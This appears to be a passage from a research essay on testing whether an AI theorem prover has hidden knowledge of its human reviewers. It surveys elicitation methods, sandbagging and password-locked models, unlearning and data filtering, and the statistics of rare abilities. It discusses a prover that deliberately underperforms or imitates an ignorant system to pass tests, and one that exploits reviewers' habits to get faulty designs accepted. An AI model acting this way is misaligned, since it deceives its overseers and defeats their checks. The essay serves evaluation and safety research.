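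*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports a similar experiment on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. When the researchers deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J", Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they deleted everything except the choices, it still beat them on two. Centaur did better with the original text, so it was not ignoring the task altogether.

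The company's test could contain the same kind of shortcut. Suppose the engineers' decisions come in streaks: after accepting one design they accept the next 85% of the time, but after rejecting one they accept the next only 60% of the time. These invented rates still average out to 80%. A forecaster who knows only the previous decision then faces an average uncertainty of

0.8 × H(0.85) + 0.2 × H(0.60) = 0.8 × 0.61 + 0.2 × 0.97 ≈ 0.68 bits,

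where H(p) is the uncertainty of a decision with acceptance probability p. This removes 0.04 bits, most of the company's allowance, without so much as a glance at the design.

Psychologists want to explain behaviour, so they object to models that predict it through shortcuts. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes this objection, and adds that simple changes to an experiment can make Centaur behave in wildly implausible ways. For the company, a crude rule that predicts the engineers is as dangerous as a deep understanding of them, provided the prover can use it at work. In normal use, the prover never receives the engineers' decisions, so it could not exploit streaks in them. The testers should therefore shuffle the designs and withhold the previous decisions. If the company began reporting decisions to the prover, the testers would have to put the streaks back into the test.

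A model can also predict people well and still fail to act like them. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a game in which one of two options pays off more often until the odds reverse halfway through. A model that usually repeats the player's last choice predicts most of a sensible player's moves, but when it plays alone, it keeps choosing the same option after the reversal. Centaur behaved this way in some runs. It predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when each model played alone, Llama played more like the learner.

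The two groups disagree about another game, in which players decide how long to explore before settling on one option. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned and explored about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, Centaur did not adjust its exploration to the number of turns left, a difference that may not show up in averages.

The prover would do harm by choosing what to submit, which is closer to playing than to predicting. The testers could therefore add a second task, in which the prover picks designs from a pool of old ones. They would then check whether the engineers had accepted more than 80% of its picks. A prover might do well on one task and badly on the other, so the company should count the better result.

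Even a perfect version of Centaur would be a poor guide to one team of engineers. Psych-101 is strongly biased towards Western, educated participants and leaves out information such as their age and personality. *AI that thinks like us?* (Sang, 2025) describes another model, Be.FM, that does infer such traits. But the classic experiments would test only knowledge of general traits, not of the company's own reviewers.

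### Stronger ways of asking

A score of 0.01 bits with a plain prompt is weak evidence about what the prover knows, because the prompt doesn't explain what P means. The testers should try increasingly strong methods of elicitation, which means getting a system to show what it can do. Each row in the table includes the help from the rows above it, and all the figures are invented.

| What the testers add | What it might bring out | Bits removed |
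|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt: one design and the statement about P | Knowledge that the prover already connects with the question | 0.010 |
| Worked examples: 40 other designs, each marked with whether P holds | Knowledge that it has but had not connected with the question | 0.012 |
| Tools: a circuit simulator and a statistics program | Patterns that it can find only by calculation | 0.013 |
| Long reasoning: a thousand times as many steps before it answers | Conclusions about reviewers that it can derive | 0.015 |

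The best result, 0.015 bits, would let the prover sort designs into two groups with acceptance rates of about 86% and 74%. Fine-tuning is stronger than any of these methods, but it changes the prover's weights, which raises a separate question about what the prover knew beforehand.

The gains can be far larger than in this example. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain type. Another team gave the same model a better scaffold (the surrounding program that supplies tools and organises the work), and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Anyone relying on the first result would have thought the model almost harmless in this respect.

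Longer reasoning can also make a large difference. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and that some tasks took as many as 50 million. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI notes that this makes accurate testing increasingly expensive, because even a modest improvement on hard tasks takes exponentially more computation.

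Long reasoning may help less when the task is to predict people. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, extra computation helps most when a system can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and very little when feedback is absent or slow. On a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. The prover can simulate a circuit but not an engineer, so it cannot easily tell a good theory about its reviewers from a bad one. The worked examples weaken this argument, because the prover can check a theory against the 40 decisions they contain.

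The company should record how it obtained each result. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue that a claim about a model's ability describes only one test set-up if it omits the method of elicitation. Among the papers on reasoning models that they examined in full text, only about a fifth reported whether reasoning was switched on. A result such as "The prover removes 0.015 bits" is likewise incomplete unless the company also reports the number of examples, the tools and the length of the reasoning.

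### What the best score leaves open

Let b(m) be the number of bits the prover removes when the testers use method m. Its ability is the highest value that any possible method would reach, which cannot be less than the highest value among the methods they tried:

ability = max over all m of b(m) ≥ max over the methods tried of b(m) = 0.015.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the two sides. A test result is a lower bound because a better method can reveal that the gap was larger than people thought, while a worse one cannot reduce the ability testers have already seen. The improvement from 0.010 to 0.015 shows that the plain prompt had a gap of at least 0.005 bits, but not how much of the gap is left. The jump from 5% to 71% came from a single change of method, so the small gains from one row of the table to the next do not show that the testers are near the limit.

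The bound holds for the true values of b(m), but the testers have only estimates from a limited number of decisions. If they try many methods, the best score will probably be partly due to luck, so they should choose the method using one batch of decisions and measure it on another.

### A chess network that plays below its knowledge

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a network's ordinary output can fall short of what the network represents. The study examined Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human chess players. The user sets the players' rating to one of eleven levels, and Maia-2 predicts what players at that level would do, including their mistakes. The weights stay the same at every setting.

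The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 chooses a serious mistake at the lowest skill setting and the best move at higher ones. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, to test whether the network represents less about the position when it imitates a weak player or represents the same things and uses them differently. The probes' average accuracy stayed near 96% at every setting. A probe trained at one setting also worked well at the others, so the network kept the information in much the same place.

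Retraining only Maia-2's output layer raised the share of positions in which the model chose the best move from 14.4% to 82.8% in the lowest band of ratings. That layer turns the final activations into a choice of move and holds about 8% of the weights.

| Change to the network | Best moves in the lowest band |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Strengthen randomly chosen features | 16.3% |
| Strengthen features linked to the relevant chess concept | 42.7% |
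| Retrain the output layer on the highest setting only | 80.0% |
| Retrain the output layer on all settings | 82.8% |

The retraining does not seem to have simply taught the network better chess. The correct answers in the training examples were moves that Maia-2 already chose at its highest setting, and the researchers tested the new output layers on positions outside the training set. An output layer trained only on activations from the highest setting worked almost as well at the lowest. The activations must therefore have contained the information needed for good moves even when the network was choosing bad ones.

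The size of the effect is partly due to the researchers keeping only positions in which the setting changes a mistake into the best move. Jiao and colleagues also note that their study concerns chess and does not show that language models work the same way or that anything hid its ability on purpose. The knowledge they recovered is about threats and undefended pieces, not about people. But the gap does not depend on an unusual prompt or bad intentions, since Maia-2 was matching weak players, as its training had rewarded it for doing.

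A prover could have such a gap for an equally innocent reason. Its training rewards correct proofs and circuits that meet their specifications, and neither task requires it to report which faults the engineers miss. Its activations might contain the information needed to predict those faults even if its answers are no more accurate than guessing from the base rate. The testers should at least vary the setting in which they ask, for example by presenting a design as the prover's own work in one trial and as somebody else's in another.

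### Can a test show that an ability is missing?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests of behaviour cannot establish an upper bound on what a system can do. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out all of an ability, and further training, better tools or a new way of interacting with the system might draw out more. A system may also pick up a missing skill from its inputs while it works, so even one that fails every part of a dangerous task in testing may later succeed.

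They distinguish between misuse and a system that acts on its own. Testers only have to be better than human attackers at eliciting the system's abilities if the danger comes from those attackers, but they have to match whatever use the system can make of its own abilities if the danger comes from the system itself. The company faces the second case, because its engineers don't want to help the prover deceive them. The risk therefore depends on what the prover could do with its knowledge of the engineers, even if the testers are bad at eliciting that knowledge.

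A failed test can still be useful. Barnett and Thiergart say that failure is not strong evidence of inability on its own, so other evidence could strengthen the case. If the same methods reliably draw the planted habit out of the company's positive controls, the prover's low score should increase confidence that it lacks that kind of knowledge. But the conclusion would still be probabilistic, and it would depend on how closely the controls resemble the prover.

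Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proved a limit on what testing can show. The theory describes a system by which inputs it can tell apart. A system that cannot tell two inputs apart must give both the same answer, so it will get at least one wrong if they need different answers, but a system that can tell them apart can still give both the same answer. So a system that draws every distinction a weaker one draws could, in principle, answer every question exactly as the weaker one would. Nobody who saw only the answers could then tell which system produced them, however hard the test or skilled the tester.

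In the company's case, a prover with no knowledge of the engineers and one that can predict them could give the same answers throughout the test. Mahran concludes that a safety case based on behaviour alone can establish that an ability is missing only if it assumes the system cooperates.

The proof assumes that each answer depends only on the current input, with no memory of earlier questions, and it counts any random choice as part of that input. It also assumes that a system either can or cannot tell two inputs apart, whereas real networks may do so unreliably. Most importantly, it shows that a matching pattern of answers exists, not that the system could work it out or would try to. The proof also applies only to a fixed system. Fine-tuning produces a different system, whose answers might reveal what the original's did not.

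The theory also concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient. The prover has to notice a single misplaced wire, so it can tell almost any two circuits apart, whether or not it knows anything about engineers. The company needs to know whether the prover can use those distinctions to make a forecast. Mahran's proof shows that behaviour cannot settle this with certainty, but it gives no estimate of how likely a hidden ability is.

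A defender of restricted AI can reply that the prover has neither a reason nor the means to hide anything. Language models can underperform deliberately when researchers prompt or train them to, but those models were trained on a great deal of text about tests and the people who set them. To pass for an ignorant prover, the company's prover would have to recognise that it was in a test, have something to gain from failing, and know what an ignorant prover would answer. Mahran acknowledges the last requirement, saying that to imitate a weaker system, a stronger one must know how the weaker one's behaviour looks to the evaluator.

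I think the reply has force, but it comes close to assuming what the company wants to show.

The test assumes that the prover knows nothing about its testers, but the company has deliberately not promised that the prover is unaware of its makers. Evidence for that assumption has to come from the training data, not from the test.

The reply also deals only with concealment. In Mahran's theory, a cooperative system passes whenever the distinctions it draws allow it to, which requires it to know how the evaluator sees the task. A prover with nothing to hide may still fail to understand what P stands for, and its answers would then look just like those of a prover that knows nothing about the engineers. Worked examples make this misunderstanding less likely, but each one also shows the prover what the engineers decided about a real design. If its score improves after many examples, the prover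 may have either understood the question or learned the answer from the examples.

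## Fine-tuning to tell existing knowledge from new learning

Fine-tuning avoids much of the difficulty of questioning the prover. The testers take 2,000 old designs, label each with the engineers' decision, train the prover to predict the label, and then test it on other designs. Suppose its predictions remove 0.03 bits of uncertainty per decision, twice as much as with the best method that didn't change its weights. (All figures about the prover are still invented.) The information about the engineers may have been in the prover before fine-tuning, or it may have come from the 2,000 decisions.

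### Why fine-tuning draws out more than prompting

A prompt works only if the prover already connects the question with what it knows, whereas fine-tuning can build that connection. To test how reliably it does so, researchers need models that they know have hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

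For tasks with long answers, such as writing a computer program, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. A decision to accept or reject carries even less, so the company should expect to need at least a few hundred. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also recovered performance on other kinds. Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations were often wrong or when the model could not imitate them.

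*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on similar models. A summary of the paper ranks fine-tuning first. Giving worked examples and writing the start of the model's answer for it both did reasonably well, but adding a direction to the model's activations was ineffective.

Sometimes fine-tuning changes a model too little to have taught it much. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between an original model and a fully fine-tuned one. A hundred 32-bit weights hold at most 3,200 bits, which seems too little for a new skill in mathematics or reading. This reasoning would not help the company, because the prover needs only 6 bits to record which of a chip's 64 blocks the engineers always skip.

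### One score, two explanations

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models had the hidden abilities because they had hidden those abilities themselves. They point out that in other fine-tuning experiments it is often unclear whether training brings out an ability the model still has or teaches it again. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour that it would never have produced by itself.

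The speed at which a model learns facts during fine-tuning is a better guide to what it already knew than its final score. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, taught a version of Llama the official code numbers of 800 medical terms. Beforehand, they asked it for each code 50 times, with some randomness in its answers, and counted it as having latent knowledge of a code if it was right at least once. It learned those codes after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, and the others after 11.4. By the twentieth pass, it had learned 98% of the codes it had latent knowledge of and 70% of the rest, so judging by the final score alone would greatly overstate what it knew before training.

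One remedy is to fine-tune a model on some facts and test it on others that nobody could guess from the first set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied this to unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. When the supposedly removed facts came from the models' main training, fine-tuning on some of them restored at least 88% of the models' original accuracy on the others, so unlearning had hidden most of the information without removing it. A model that had never learned any of the facts should gain nothing from this procedure.

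The company has no such set of independent facts, because a few habits explain thousands of the engineers' decisions. It could fine-tune the prover on decisions about memory circuits and test it on radio circuits, but an engineer who hurries over one kind probably hurries over the other, so even a prover with no prior knowledge of the engineers would improve somewhat. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* identifies another problem with keeping the two sets apart. A model that underperforms only on the test tasks may continue to do so, because nothing in its fine-tuning trains it to stop.

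### A control with no human traces

To find out how much a prover can learn from the decisions alone, the company builds a control, a second prover of the same size and structure. It trains the control for just as long, but on proofs from a random search and circuits that a program generated without human examples. The company then fine-tunes both provers on the same 2,000 decisions. Suppose the control then removes 0.02 bits. Its earlier training included no human designs, so its forecasts must come from the decisions and from whatever it can deduce about circuits and reviewers in general.

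Without such a baseline, the number of training steps means little. Deeb and Roger make this criticism of earlier unlearning tests, which could not show whether a given relearning time indicated hidden or missing information. *UNO* (2025) shows that even the direction of the result can vary. It compares image generators that have unlearned a category of image with generators retrained without that category. After a little fine-tuning, the unlearned models produced fewer images from the forgotten category than the retrained models did for handwritten digits, but more for photographs of faces.

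The control must also be about as capable as the prover. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They trained a small language model to classify news, suppressed its ability to tell two of the categories apart, and counted the training steps it took to recover.

| Model | Steps to reach the required accuracy |
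|---|---|
| After suppression | 252 |
| Random weights | More than 1,000 |
| Ordinary pretrained model, never trained on the news task | 75 |

The suppressed model seems to have kept a good deal of its knowledge when compared with the random network, but none when compared with the pretrained model. Neither comparison is fair, because the random network has no language ability and the pretrained model was much worse at the other news categories.

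The prover may be better at circuits than the company's control, because human designs contain good engineering as well as traces of the engineers. The 0.01-bit difference might then reflect general skill at circuits. To check, the company can fine-tune both systems on the decisions of the artificial reviewer, which follows an arbitrary rule. If both learn that rule equally fast but the prover learns the engineers' habits faster, general skill is a less likely explanation.

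### Excess description length

In January 2026, a proposal appeared for measuring in bits how much a model absorbs from its fine-tuning data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the scheme that Voita and Titov used for probes, in which a sender transmits labels to a receiver and both train the same model as they go. Excess description length (EDL) is the cost of sending the training labels this way, minus what the finished model would need for the same number of new ones:

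EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*).

For the prover, xᵢ is a design and yᵢ is the engineers' decision about it. ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the model's loss on that decision, −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ), after training only on earlier decisions. n is the number of training decisions, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new decisions.

Before fine-tuning, the prover removes 0.01 of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty in a decision, so its average surprise is 0.71 bits. After fine-tuning, its average surprise falls to 0.69 bits. The table shows two ways this drop could have happened.

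| Average surprise on the first pass | Cost of the 2,000 training decisions | Finished prover's cost for 2,000 new ones | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 for the first 100 decisions, then 0.69 | 1,382 bits | 1,380 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.71 for the first 1,000 decisions, then 0.70 | 1,410 bits | 1,380 bits | 30 bits |

In the slower case, further passes through the same decisions lower the surprise to 0.69. Both cases end with the same score, but the slower prover had to learn fifteen times as much information to reach it.

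Donoway and colleagues associate elicitation with an EDL that is small relative to the improvement, and they expect EDL per example to fall steadily in that case as the dataset grows. When training has to teach something new, total EDL is large and EDL per example may rise at first. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. There is some evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference, as Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand reduced the information it later needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

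EDL separates useful learning from memorisation. If the company shuffles the decisions among the designs, the prover may memorise them, but this will not help it with new designs, so the EDL should be close to zero. A clearly positive value on shuffled decisions would mean the test has a mistake.

A low EDL does not show whether the prover already knew a fact or merely found it easy to learn. If the engineers tend to miss faults in clock circuits, the prover could learn this from a few dozen decisions because it already represents those circuits, even if its data before fine-tuning contained no trace of an engineer. The control would learn the rule just as easily, so the company should compare the two EDLs rather than draw conclusions from a low value for the prover alone. An early burst of learning may also show only that the prover has worked out the form of the question, so Donoway and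 colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. They add that EDL depends on the training method and does not measure knowledge. A prover that forecast the engineers perfectly before fine-tuning would have an EDL of zero, because it had nothing left to learn.

At this scale, chance would hide the difference between 2 and 30. A rejection takes 2 more bits to send than an acceptance, so the total for 2,000 decisions varies randomly by about 36 bits. Giving the prover and the control the same decisions in the same order cancels much of this noise, but the company would still have to repeat the exercise with different batches.

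### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran the largest public test of whether filtered models stay ignorant under fine-tuning. They tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models, using a harmless set of exam questions as a substitute for the dangerous knowledge.

Their filter has two stages. A simple program flags documents that contain at least two terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then decides which flagged documents to remove. Filtering takes less than 1% as much computation as training the model. For their strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training set.

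The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They had to fix the exam before using it, because always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%. On a version that does not show the model all the options together, the filtered models scored at about chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

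O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on text about the removed subject. The filtered models were substantially resistant to relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models given safeguards after training could resist. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up far sooner, but they measured how well it predicted medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues measured correct answers.

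They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. This soon undid the safeguards added after training, but the filtered models knew no more about the removed subject than before. The company can run the same test by training the prover further on unrelated proofs, which teach it nothing about engineers. If its forecasts improve, the prover must be using something it already had. If they don't, that is weaker evidence that it has no such knowledge, because unrelated training might not bring out hidden knowledge.

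The filtered models could still use information supplied with a question, and they answered well when given a relevant summary of a scientific paper. Likewise, a prover that had never encountered a trace of its reviewers could make good use of a report on their habits.

Filtering has been less successful against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that require no particular facts. If they are right, filtering should be better at keeping out the habits of one team of engineers than at keeping out general traits that show up throughout technical work.

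### The same model in another form

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might succeed where theirs failed. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the more basic assumption that a model with less information about a subject must take longer to learn it.

Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs, just as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both equal 12. Adding 1 to the first factor raises the product to 16 in one case and 18 in the other. Likewise, two forms of a network can behave identently before training but learn at different speeds. Because both forms contain the same information, any minimum relearning time guaranteed by information alone must be the same for both, so it cannot exceed the time the faster form takes. Rosati and colleagues prove this and construct an extreme case in which a model with no information about a task learns it perfectly in one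 step, which shows that even a complete absence of information does not guarantee slow relearning.

They tested the idea on two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the filtered subject, measured after 293 training steps and averaged over three runs.

| Model | Questions used for training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |
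| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, faster form | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, slower form | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Changing the filtered model's weights without changing its behaviour made it match the unfiltered model on the training questions. A similar change made the unfiltered model, whose training data was intact, slower than the filtered one.

Rosati and colleagues show that the gap between the original forms of the filtered and unfiltered models is not, by itself, evidence of a barrier created by filtering. In their introduction, they go further than their data support and call the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found an artifact of how the models' weights were expressed. The faster form of the filtered model still did worse than the unfiltered model on new questions, although with only 100 such questions this could be chance. They also sped up only the filtered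 model, while a fair comparison would use the fastest available form of each. And 293 steps on exam questions is a very different test from 10,000 steps on scientific text. Elsewhere they limit the conclusion to their own runs and training budget.

The company's argument from the data processing inequality still holds, because it concerns what the prover can forecast with its present weights and inputs. Rosati and colleagues state that their results do not affect such limits. But the company cannot infer from the inequality how quickly the prover would learn about the engineers once it received their decisions.

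Slow relearning is now much weaker evidence of ignorance, as the slowed unfiltered model shows. Nobody at the company would deliberately make the prover learn slowly, but ordinary training can have a similar effect. Rosati and colleagues found that a small language model tended to take longer to relearn a task if it had studied the task early in training rather than later. They also prove for a very simple model that later training can almost erase an example's effect on behaviour while the weights still record it exactly. EDL has the same weakness because it depends on how training proceeds.

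The company can still make a useful comparison by looking for the fastest way to train each system. It should try several training methods and several equivalent forms of the weights on the prover, the control, and the copies with a planted habit that served as positive controls for the probes. If the copies relearn their fictional reviewer's habit much faster than the control learns it, the test can detect a trace of that strength. If the prover then learns the real engineers' habits no faster than the control under any of these conditions, it probably holds no equally strong trace of them. This is a judgement based on experience with similar systems, and the test could miss a habit stored in some other way.

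### When the 0.03 matters and when the 0.01 does

A prover that removes 0.03 bits could sort its designs into two equal piles, with the engineers accepting about 88% of one and 72% of the other. If it submitted only the better pile, it could cut its rejection rate from 20% to 12%.

The company should use the full 0.03 if the engineers' decisions might reach the prover while it is in service, either as feedback or as training data for a new job. How much the prover knew beforehand would then not matter, because a fault placed using newly learned knowledge is just as hard to catch. The 0.03 is below the limit of 0.05, but it describes the effect of 2,000 decisions, and a busy team might produce 10,000. Better fine-tuning might also extract more from the same 2,000, so an elicitation gap remains.

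The comparison with the control matters more if the company keeps the decisions away from the prover. The control's gain of 0.02 bits shows how much a system without human designs can learn from the decisions, which the prover will not receive when it is in use. The prover's extra 0.01 bits suggest that the human-drawn designs gave it a head start.

That figure may understate the head start. If the prover knew from its training data that engineers skim clock circuits, and the 2,000 decisions show the same habit, the control will learn it from them and the difference will shrink. The company should also compare the two systems earlier in fine-tuning. Suppose that after 100 decisions the prover removes 0.025 bits and the control only 0.005. The difference of 0.02 is twice the final one, and a better indication of what the prover knew before fine-tuning. The company should also run the earlier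 prompting tests on the control, since a head start might show up there without any fine-tuning.

The 0.01 difference may also be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the company would need about 1,200 test decisions for a true difference of that size to reach two standard errors, or nearly 6,000 if the two systems' forecasts have little in common. It would also need to train several provers and several controls, because two training runs on the same data can differ this much by chance.

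If the difference persists, and the control is equally good at circuits, the company can no longer claim that its training data contain no usable trace of the engineers. Its claim that the prover stays below 0.05 bits may still be true, but it now depends on the prover being too weak to make full use of the trace. The company would do better to look for the source of the trace, starting with the faults that survived review in its old designs, and train the prover again without them.

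## How much margin is needed as capability grows

After fine-tuning, the prover's forecasts remove 0.03 bits of uncertainty per decision, and the company has set its limit at 0.05. The margin is the distance between the highest level a test has measured and the level the company considers dangerous. Here it is 0.02 bits, or 1.7-fold as a ratio. (As before, all figures about the prover are invented.)

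The margin has to cover three errors: the test decisions may have been unrepresentative by chance, the testers may not have brought out everything the prover can do, and the prover the company runs next year may be more capable than the one it tested. The company can calculate an allowance for chance, but the other two allowances depend on methods and algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

### Sampling error

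Scores on individual decisions vary a great deal. If the prover gives a design an 88% chance of acceptance and the engineers accept it, the prover beats the base rate by 0.14 bits. If they reject it, the prover does worse than the base rate by 0.74. For forecasts of this quality the standard deviation is about 0.285 bits, so with N test decisions the 95% upper bound on the true average is

0.03 + 1.645 × 0.285/√N.

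With 500 decisions, the bound is 0.051 bits, so the company cannot claim that the prover is below the limit. With 2,000 decisions, the bound is about 0.040 bits, which leaves a 1.2-fold margin.

An average can also hide a rare ability. Suppose that in one long run of reasoning out of a hundred, the prover works out a theory of its reviewers that predicts every decision, and in the other 99 it works out nothing. On average, it removes only 0.007 bits of uncertainty. To look for such an ability, the testers can count successful runs instead. They start the prover afresh each time and call a run a success if its forecasts beat the limit on enough decisions that luck is an unlikely explanation.

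Suppose they see no success in n independent runs. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 500 runs without a success, the testers can exclude only success rates above about 0.6%.

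The company also needs to know how many runs to plan. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses. If the system is dangerous, its success rate is p, and if it is acceptable, the rate is a fraction r of that, or rp. The chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − rp)ⁿ in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which a clean result multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous, and for small p this factor is close to e^(−np(1 − r)). If the company wants it to be no larger than t, it needs

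n ≥ −ln t / (p(1 − r)).

When the acceptable rate is zero and t is 0.05, this gives 3/p, the rule of three again. The table uses r = 0.5 and t = 0.1, so the acceptable rate is half the dangerous one and a clean result should cut the odds of danger by a factor of ten. It assumes the prover makes 100,000 runs in a year of service.

| | Common ability | Rare ability |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate p | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
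| Runs needed | 458 | 460,514 |
| Chance that 520 runs show no success at this rate | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Successes expected in a year of service | 1,000 | 1 |

A modest test is good evidence against the common ability, because a prover that had it would almost certainly have shown it. A prover with the rare ability would almost certainly pass the same test without showing it, but might still get one dangerous design through review each year, and the company might manufacture that chip by the million. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the chance that the ability shows on a single run. In the worked figures, Kaur assumes a tester could manage at most 100,000 independent trials. The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items, too few to give 95% confidence that the rate is below even one in a thousand.

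Higher stakes further increase the number of runs needed. Kaur sets t to 1/(L × O), where L is how many times worse it would be to deploy a dangerous system than to delay a safe one, and O is the odds before the test that the system is dangerous. If L is 100 and the odds are even, t is 0.01, and the company needs 915 runs for the common ability and 921,028 for the rare one.

These figures also assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the testers take 25 similar problems from each chip project, and results within a project have a correlation of 0.1. The usual statistical correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so 458 runs count as about 135 independent ones. The bound also applies to new kinds of design only if the company can argue that the prover would behave similarly on them, however many runs the testers make on old designs.

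Making a test more discriminating can help where making it larger cannot. How rare an ability appears depends on how it is tested, and a skilled tester who adapts each question to the last answer may find it far more often. Kaur counts such a campaign as a single trial, however many questions it contains, but that trial can provide strong evidence. The company could measure how strong by running the campaign on the copies of the prover with a planted habit. If a campaign detects the habit in 90% of those copies and raises a false alarm on 10% of untouched ones, finding nothing in the prover divides the odds that it has such a habit by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed test for an ability that shows up once in a thousand trials would need about 4,400 questions to match this. As with any positive control, the result is reliable only to the extent that the copies resemble the prover.

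### The elicitation gap

The margin was wider when the testers knew less about how to question the prover.

| Strongest method so far | Bits removed | Margin | Rejections it could avoid per 100 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.010 | 5-fold | 4.7 |
| Examples, tools and long reasoning | 0.015 | 3.3-fold | 5.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 2,000 decisions | 0.030 | 1.7-fold | 8.1 |
| Company's limit | 0.050 | None | 10.3 |

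The prover was the same in the first and second rows, so part of the original 5-fold margin existed only because the testers had prompted it badly. The last gain counts in full only if the prover could receive the engineers' decisions when in use.

The last column shows that a ratio of bits overstates the company's margin. For small advantages, the number of bits grows roughly with the square of the change in the acceptance rate. A prover that is 5-fold below the limit in bits is therefore only about 2.2-fold below it in the number of rejections it could avoid, and a 1.7-fold margin in bits is only a 1.3-fold margin in rejections.

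Published gains vary so much that it is hard to predict how much further a margin might fall. In the 2024 example of GPT-4 Turbo and software flaws, a better scaffold raised the success rate fourteenfold. Modern testers would not begin with such a weak scaffold, but even a gain a fraction of that size would use up the prover's margin.

Training models to reason at length before answering produced another large gain. The research group Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index. On Anthropic's version of this index, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127 and its reasoning model o3 scores 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss,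 meaning they predicted text about equally well after the first stage of training. Much of the difference in their scores came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to success.

Epoch AI also reports that the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. The two indices are not identical, but the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 roughly equal about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate. Anyone who tested only GPT-4o to estimate what could be built on a model like it would have missed the whole 22-point gain.

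Reinforcement learning is unusually easy to apply to a theorem prover because a program can check every proof. The company should therefore include it among its elicitation methods, even if it does not currently plan to train the prover that way.

The company can use the planted habits to estimate its elicitation gap, because it knows how predictable it made the fictional reviewer. Suppose someone who knew the habit perfectly could remove 0.05 bits, and the testers' best method recovers 0.03, or 60%, from a copy that has learned it. If the testers did equally well on the real prover, its score of 0.03 would correspond to 0.05 bits of actual ability, leaving no margin. This correction may be too severe, since the copy may have learned the habit imperfectly, or too lenient, since the task is easier for testers who know what sort of habit to expect. The same exercise provides the detection rate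 that Kaur thinks should accompany every clean result. Kaur writes that laboratories often have suitable control models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

### Growth after the test

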